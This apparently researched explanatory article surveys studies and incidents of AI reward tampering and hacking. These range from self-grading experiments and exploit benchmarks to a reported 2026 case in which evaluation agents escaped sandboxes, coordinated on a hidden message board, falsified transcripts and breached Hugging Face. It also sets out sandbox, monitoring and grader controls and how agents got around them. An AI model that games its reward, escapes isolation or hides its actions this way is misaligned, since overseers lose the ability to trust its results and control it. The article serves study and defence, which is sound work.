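Africa and Ting varied only whether the model controlled its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. An outside measure scored every answer. For summaries it was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

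In the Control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the outside score. In the Honest condition, it also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but its reward was still the outside score. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward was its own grade. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

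On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the training program ignored the grade. Control over the reward added about 0.37, and the rest of the overconfidence occurred without that incentive. Some of it may come from the accuracy measure, since a good summary can share few words with the reference.

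Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers. In the Selfgrade condition it was about 0.20 for film reviews, while the Honest models showed almost none on reviews or arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a model gains more from a guaranteed reward when it is less likely to earn one honestly. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to tamper with its grades and still do its task. But the update strengthens both the answer and the grade, so in the Selfgrade condition a high grade reinforces whatever answer came before it.

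These results agree with Africa and Ting's proof that tampering that always succeeds beats honest work. They are weaker evidence about the models' dispositions, because nobody gave the Honest models control of their reward after training. Training probably hadn't made those models less willing to inflate their grades, since it never penalized inflated grades. The experiment also didn't test Africa and Ting's warning that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward.

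### Fewer openings in the test environment

Africa and Ting's models could tamper simply by writing a number. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested whether agents given more varied ways to tamper would use them, and whether blocking them made the agents worse at their tasks. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked in a sealed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access. Their tasks, all of which had honest solutions, were to process data, search logs, speed up programs and rebuild datasets from fragments.

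A grader outside the environment recomputed the answers. Separate rules checked the record of each run for exploits, such as reading a file of answers, editing a scoring script or inventing the results of a skipped step. In one task the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two calls. The run counted as an exploit even though the answer was correct.

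The table gives the exploit rates for nine of the models, none of which is its developer's latest.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

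DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The large difference in their behavior suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although their training also differed in other ways.

The harder tasks offered the same exploits, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All thirteen models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks. An agent may therefore have a good record on easy tasks only because solving them honestly was easier than using the exploits.

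Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. The first removed files the agent didn't need, and the second randomised file names or intermediate values. The third checked each step by recomputing its result. The fourth protected the grader's files and rejected badly formatted answers.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
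| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

If the changes had worked independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%, so the actual rate of 0.8% suggests that they blocked largely different exploits. The agents didn't need what the restrictions removed, so their success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

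Some of the smaller figures don't fit the stated sample sizes, so the large differences matter more than the exact values. Thaman ran ten instances of each type of task per model, with six steps each, and 35 longer chains of steps. Even counting every step and chain separately, one exploit would be at least 1% of a model's runs on one type of task, yet the reported rates go as low as 0.3%. The original environment's 6.5% is also higher than the 4.6% average across the thirteen models on standard tasks, possibly because the 6.5% includes harder tasks.

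Thaman hardened the environment without retraining the models, so they would presumably return to the old exploits if the hardening were removed. New exploits may also appear, and Thaman expects hardening to become less effective unless evaluators keep improving it.

### Tampering without practice

A model can also develop a tendency to tamper with its reward without ever having had access to it. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) by training a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the earliest task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

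The researchers then gave the model a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. It had never trained in this setting, but it edited the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the edit in seven of those 45. A model that had trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials.

During training, this model was never rewarded for editing the reward code. It became disposed to do so by cheating on other tasks, so locking the code would not have changed that disposition. To prevent it, the researchers would also have had to stop rewarding the earlier cheating.

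The researchers also added ordinary safety training to the sequence of tasks, using a second model that scored responses for being helpful, honest and harmless. This did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than the model that had never learned to cheat. Because the opportunity to tamper was the same before and after retraining, the reduction reflects a change in the model's disposition.

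The researchers made tampering unusually likely by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private space for planning. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how often models in use at the time would tamper in realistic settings.

### What else cheating teaches

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used a more realistic setting. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers first gave the model hints about how to manipulate its rewards.

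After the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help with the code for their own safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. This spread of misbehaviour from one task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

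The instructions given during training strongly affected how far the bad behaviour spread. Models strictly warned against reward hacking became much more misaligned, while models given permission to hack became much less so. Anthropic calls this permission an inoculation prompt and attributes its effect to the model having no reason to associate permitted cheating with dishonesty or sabotage. Unlike a lock, inoculation leaves the model able to cheat, and the model still does, but cheating has less effect on the rest of its behaviour.

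If a model is told not to cheat but can still do so, it earns reward for disobeying. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also trained models under prompts that prohibited hacking. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models often concealed their hacks in their written reasoning or presented them as legitimate.

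Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and included a version in which the model couldn't cheat. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway. They then measured misalignment in simulated situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

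Across five training runs, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment, where higher is worse. Models that had permission to hack scored about the same as those that never learned to. Misalignment also stayed low in models trained in an environment with every exploit patched.

The patched environment provides the clearest evidence in these experiments that restricting access during training can affect disposition, since models trained there behaved better in situations where the patch no longer applied. But they may have behaved well partly because they had learned little, in which case the result overstates the benefit. If the patched version kept the incorrect tests, the models could earn almost no reward, and an update that compares responses with one another has nothing to reinforce when they all fail.

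Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate models before reinforcement learning by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models then spoke favourably of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But they learned to hack sooner than models that had not read the documents, and once they did, they scored worse, between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore poor evidence of how learning to hack will affect it.

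Permission may not work reliably either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication from 2026 that found no measurable benefit from it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect in a related study. Patching the exploit removes the need for permission, but developers can do this only if they know about the exploit.

### When training leaves the exploit open

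Some exploits come from how the reward is defined, so reinforcement learning has to overcome them without a patch. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tests this with a text version of the gridworlds. The researchers first evaluated four models without further training. Each received the grid as text and the available moves, but no explanation of the goal. All four did well in the whisky world, where drinking lowers the observed reward.

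The only world with a way to tamper was the tomato garden with its bucket. Three of the four models earned much more observed reward there than true reward:

| Model | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

These models may have been confused rather than intent on tampering, since nobody had told them to water tomatoes. In a boat-race world, explaining the goal to Qwen3-235B-Instruct raised its true score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without an explanation. Good scores can also be misleading. The Thinking model scored well in the off-switch world because it mistook the square that shut it down for an object to collect.

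The researchers then trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both measures. In the boat race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth over one rewarded square, which earned about 22 points of observed reward but left the true score near 0. They never tried the full lap, which would have earned more, so training could not reinforce it.

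In the Absent Supervisor world, which penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, although the researchers stopped its training early to save money. Its true performance had improved, but it still took the shortcut when unsupervised.

Several changes to the training failed to solve these problems. The researchers gave the model credit for individual steps, showed it more of its own history and encouraged it to explore. Encouraging exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Rewarding the model for making its output more random either had no effect or made it incoherent.

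These results show that a capable model won't necessarily stop using an exploit while training continues to reward it. They don't show whether restricting access to the reward signal would have helped, because the researchers didn't test this. The researchers also didn't train any model in the tomato garden, so the training results concern other forms of reward hacking rather than tampering.

### Rewarding one step at a time

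A different approach leaves the exploit available but stops training from reinforcing the plan that leads to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the earlier steps that made it possible, so an agent can learn to spend one step corrupting the evaluation of the next. MONA trains each step only on its own reward:

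r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the reward for its current step. The MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about that step, but it gains nothing by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

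In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had withheld.

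MONA used the same scores, but the reward for the program no longer reinforced the choice of tests. The model earned less observed reward and wrote better programs. Under both methods, the model tried the trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them as a way to make the second step easier. The model had been prompted to program badly so that it would have room to improve, which may have affected how it learned.

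In a gridworld experiment on sensor tampering, the agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could score with both boxes by first pushing one in front of the camera. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 points for the first and 1.75 for the second. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning distance it still did the task without tampering.

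The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step. In another two-step task, a model had to leave a forbidden fact out of a summary that it would later use to make a decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to hint at the fact without alerting a monitor, and with MONA it did not. Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on how well a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The hints returned because they improved the copy's decisions and so earned approval.

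MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so a model could still write a program that only returns the answers needed to pass its tests. Training with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

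In the test-writing task, MONA made the model less inclined to write trivial tests but left it able to do so. It only withheld reinforcement for the exploit, so a model that had learned to hack elsewhere might still write trivial tests. No experiment tested whether the exploit would return if ordinary reinforcement learning followed MONA training.

### Exploits that spread between agents

An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent without any training of its own. Hu and colleagues trained small models on programming problems with a weak evaluator that ran files supplied by the model. The models learned to make the evaluator report success for programs that didn't work. The researchers then gave these models' programs to agents that had not trained on the weak evaluator, as examples to consult when solving different problems.

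Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak evaluator and failed a strict one. The table shows how often four larger models produced hacks after seeing programs written by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that had learned to cheat.

| Model | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
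| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.5's low rate was partly due to the test allowing only one attempt. When its first program failed and it could try again with the evaluator's feedback, it produced a hack in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. Exploits also spread through a shared memory of past solutions and through written plans. When the cheating model acted only as a planner, other agents carried out its exploits. With an honest planner, the other agents almost never hacked, although they could have exploited the same weakness.

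Restricting one agent's access therefore gives limited protection if it shares its work with others that can reach the evaluator. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for when exploits spread through a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing programs by the one before:

R = kθ₁/u₀

Here θ₁ is the probability that an agent copies an exploit when one of its k examples contains it, and u₀ is the share of the agent's attempts that pass when none of the examples contains it. When exploits are rare, they become more common if R is above 1 and less common if R is below 1.

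Suppose 2% of passing programs are hacks and each agent sees five passing programs. About 10% of agents then see a hack, and if a tenth of those copy it, 1% of new submissions are hacks. The share of hacks among passing programs then rises to about 2.5% if 40% of submissions pass honestly, but falls to about 1.25% if 80% do. This fits the finding that honest solutions usually diluted the hacks across the full set of problems, but not always on hard ones. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common after the original cheating model had left, and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

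Hu and colleagues also tested code review as a safeguard. Asking an agent to check whether its own program really solved the problem reduced hacking in every model they tried, but most models still produced some hacks. In another test, a separate agent reviewed each submission. These reviewers blocked most hacks, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed the weak evaluator. Restricting the reviewer's access to the score helped here because the exploit had already corrupted the score.

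## Access restrictions in production training and recent incidents

Locking one test file takes little work, but a company that trains commercial models has to restrict access in millions of environments, and other AI agents may have built many of them.

### Sandboxes at DeepSeek

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a model can run commands without affecting other systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that supplies sandboxes for training and testing at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In each sandbox, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The training framework then scores the result, for instance by the share of tests that pass. One unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day, so if agents got past a barrier in one sandbox out of a million, it would happen about three times a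 day in that unit.

The training code runs on separate, trusted servers, and the only permitted connection between them and the sandboxes is a gateway. An agent therefore has no direct route to the program that updates it. But the score depends on what happens inside the sandbox, which also holds the evaluation scripts, so a large part of the reward process is still in the agent's own environment.

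Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from the user. The agents also looked for finished versions of the code they were supposed to write, for example by installing a newer release of the same software package. Copied code can pass every test, so the final output doesn't show how the agent got it.

Agents build many of DeepSeek's training environments and may leave reference solutions behind. Builders and the agents in training therefore use separate accounts, and DeepSeek deletes leftover data before packaging an environment for training.

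During a task, a Linux security feature called AppArmor controls which files a program can read or write and which sockets (channels for exchanging messages between programs) it can use. A process with root privileges, the highest level of control on a Linux machine, can normally override file permissions. DeepSeek's AppArmor rules apply to the agent's processes even when they run as root, so an agent can have the privileges it needs to install software and still be unable to read the logs.

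Network access depends on the task. The training framework gives each sandbox a list of permitted destinations, and small programs in the operating system's kernel block all other traffic. A task might allow downloads from the main Python package library but not the JavaScript one. The list can change between stages, so an agent could download what it needs during set-up and lose the connection before it starts the task.

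Huang and colleagues write that these controls "address only part of the problem" and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. One restriction led to a worse accident than the cheating it prevented. After DeepSeek limited access to files, an agent tried to reach protected contents indirectly and corrupted the file system, forcing it to shut down. In a case unrelated to cheating, an agent crashed the kernel by searching every file on its machine for a piece of text.

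Stronger barriers also reduce the number of environments a machine can run. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, whereas ordinary containers share the kernel of the machine they run on. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs. DeepSeek mainly uses containers for programming tasks.

Huang and colleagues did not evaluate how well the access controls work. They measured start-up times and memory and processor use, but give no figures for how often agents looked for answers before the controls were introduced or how often they succeeded afterwards.

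### Separating a task from its check

DeepSeek's controls protect answers and graders, but they can't correct a grader that checks the wrong thing. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a barrier between two models that prepare training tasks. The tasks train agents to operate ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and email, by looking at the screen. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1.

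One model, the Generator, builds the starting state and a finished state in which the task is complete. A second model, the Discriminator, writes the scoring program. It can see the instruction and both states, but not the Generator's scripts or working folder. A third model has them revise their work until the scoring program distinguishes the finished state from the starting one and the results meet several other conditions.

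Wang and colleagues separated the two roles because a model that does both tends to write a check that repeats its own construction steps. Suppose the task is to total a column of expenses, and the Generator's script puts a sum formula in a certain cell. A check written from that script might only look for the formula there. It would reject an agent that put the correct total one row lower, and accept one that typed the formula after deleting half the expenses.

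Other faults need other safeguards:

| Fault | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The check repeats the steps that built the finished state | The barrier between the two models |
| The check can't distinguish finished work from no work | Running it on both states |
| An agent could pass without doing the task | A vote by language models on the risk of hacking |
| The instruction is ambiguous or the task is impossible | The same vote, and a trial run by a capable model |

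The barrier is incomplete because the finished state may contain traces of how the Generator built it. It also restricts only the model that writes the reward function, so the agent that later trains on that function could still exploit any remaining faults.

The method produced 32,112 tasks. Training on about a third of them raised one Qwen model's success rate on a standard computer-use benchmark from 54.5% to 62.1% and another's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The tasks are evidently useful for training, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the barrier rather than from the other safeguards or the additional training.

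Wang and colleagues also confined each agent's changes to its own session, so agents using the same imitation website at the same time could not see one another's work. OpenAI intended a similar separation in its tests but did not achieve it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proved its success. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from doing high-risk cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

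The tests therefore relied heavily on isolation. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. Agents could install software from an internal copy instead of contacting public sites. These controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and let OpenAI see what each model did on the network. OpenAI also intended to keep the agents from communicating with one another.

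The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched did not take part.

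OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR concludes that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the specified way, and within hours they had found a way to produce the correct flags without solving them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would contain clues about the scorer.

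OpenAI had never switched that check on, so METR believes the flags would have been accepted. METR's explanation of the motive fits these events better than OpenAI's, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. It also exposes a weakness in hiding how a reward is computed. An agent that doesn't know how its grader works has a reason to investigate it, much as Cohen and colleagues' theoretical argument predicts.

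Because they expected this check, some agents also restricted what they saw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag, because the flag would then appear too early in its transcript, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. This is the closest these agents came to using a commitment device. Like Ainslie's pigeons, they avoided something tempting to get a larger reward, but their restraint was part of the tampering, since the larger reward was a passing score from a deceived grader.

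### Impossible tasks and leaks during training

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Time may explain part of the difference, since agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an unsolvable task can keep an agent working until its budget runs out. Still, the pattern matches the smaller experiments, in which models exploited their graders more when honest work earned little reward.

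An access restriction can make a task impossible. In May, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, but its sandbox unintentionally had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to reach the documents. Honest work on such a task earns no reward, so a restriction against reward tampering would have to block every attempt, or training would reinforce the rare ones that succeeded.

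OpenAI found that training had reinforced such successes. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. This kind of cheating and probing of systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Agents had also been using improvised message boards since May. The models in the July test had therefore already earned rewards by getting around restrictions, much like the models in earlier experiments that learned to cheat on one task and then cheated on others.

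The setting a model runs in also affects its behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The models' tendency to break into systems outside an ExploitGym task fell by a factor of more than 100. The original instructions had already told agents to use only the specified weakness, so stating a limit on the task was not enough by itself.

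### Alarms, pauses and offline training

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

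Because the run continued after the first alarm, the agents lost nothing by being noticed and had more time to look for a gap.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most outgoing network access from its research systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August OpenAI wrote that it had also paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code, and that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

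The new design puts high-risk code in virtual machines and adds two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. In September, a configuration error still let a model in training reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

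On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this work into offline environments and was resuming frontier training. It had first had its strongest models attack the barriers, and their findings concerned escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. An offline environment has to include copies of everything a task needs, or some tasks will be impossible, like those that led agents to look for a way out.

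NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of frontier training runs. At the end of each turn, a model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, a second model investigates and can search the whole transcript. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This test favors the system because its designers knew what had happened. The September alarm is better evidence, although it came only after the barrier had failed.

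By 18 November, OpenAI's position in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was that frontier training should have no live internet access and that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI still relies on sandboxes and monitoring most during training, because that is when it is least sure how a model will behave.

### Restricting what the grader sees

OpenAI's other proposals concern the reward process itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in these industries.

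The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the first guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Under these guidelines, developers should review training tasks for faults, penalise attempts to hack them and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. The last measure restricts access to the record of what an agent did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests.

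The guidelines also advise developers to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, from automated graders. Unlike DeepSeek's file permissions, which limit what the agent can reach, this rule leaves the agent's access to files, networks and the grader's code unchanged.

The rule against showing graders a model's reasoning protects the evidence that monitors use. If a grader could read the reasoning and gave a low score whenever a model wrote that it planned to cheat, training would discourage writing the plan as well as carrying it out. A model that cheated without mentioning it would keep its reward. In a causal influence diagram, hiding the reasoning deletes the arrow from the reasoning to the grader's score. An indirect path remains, because the reasoning affects the actions that the grader sees.

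Under this protection, the grader cannot see what may be the clearest sign of cheating, so it may reward a hack that a reader of the reasoning would have caught. Monitors can still read the reasoning and alert people, who can repair the task or stop the run, but by then the model may already have learned from the reward.

OpenAI has not always followed the rule against showing graders the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which this happened by accident. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor.

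The July transcripts offer some indirect support for the rule. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated scorer and worked on ways to falsify their recorded actions, but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought. If the agents had disguised their reasoning, METR could hardly have established what they wanted from Hugging Face.

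### Self-reporting and missing comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the official period began on 26 June, but nearly every transcript it read dates from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not include how the behaviour had developed in training or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's claim that cheating increased during training therefore rests on its own analysis.

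METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. A larger doubt is that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read most of the material. It did so because three people had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR caught the model making errors and accepting other agents' justifications too readily, and could not rule out that it had lied.

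Published incidents also give a distorted picture of how often restrictions work. They can overrepresent failures, because a break-in at another company attracts attention while a blocked attempt may appear only in a log. They can also leave failures out, because successful tampering can look like good work. OpenAI did not discover some of the hacks that training had rewarded until it reviewed old transcripts after the incident. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for these restrictions, because neither the number of failures nor the number of successes is known.

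The accounts also lack a comparison group. In the few months after July, OpenAI changed its isolation, monitoring, training and procedures for stopping a run, and its models changed too. If incidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. The hundredfold drop under product settings comes from varying the instructions and software around the model, not access restrictions. Wu and Tang, using locked tests, and Jose and Stastny, using a patched environment, directly compared restricted with unrestricted training, but on much smaller sets of problems. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI reports such a comparison for the models in these accounts.
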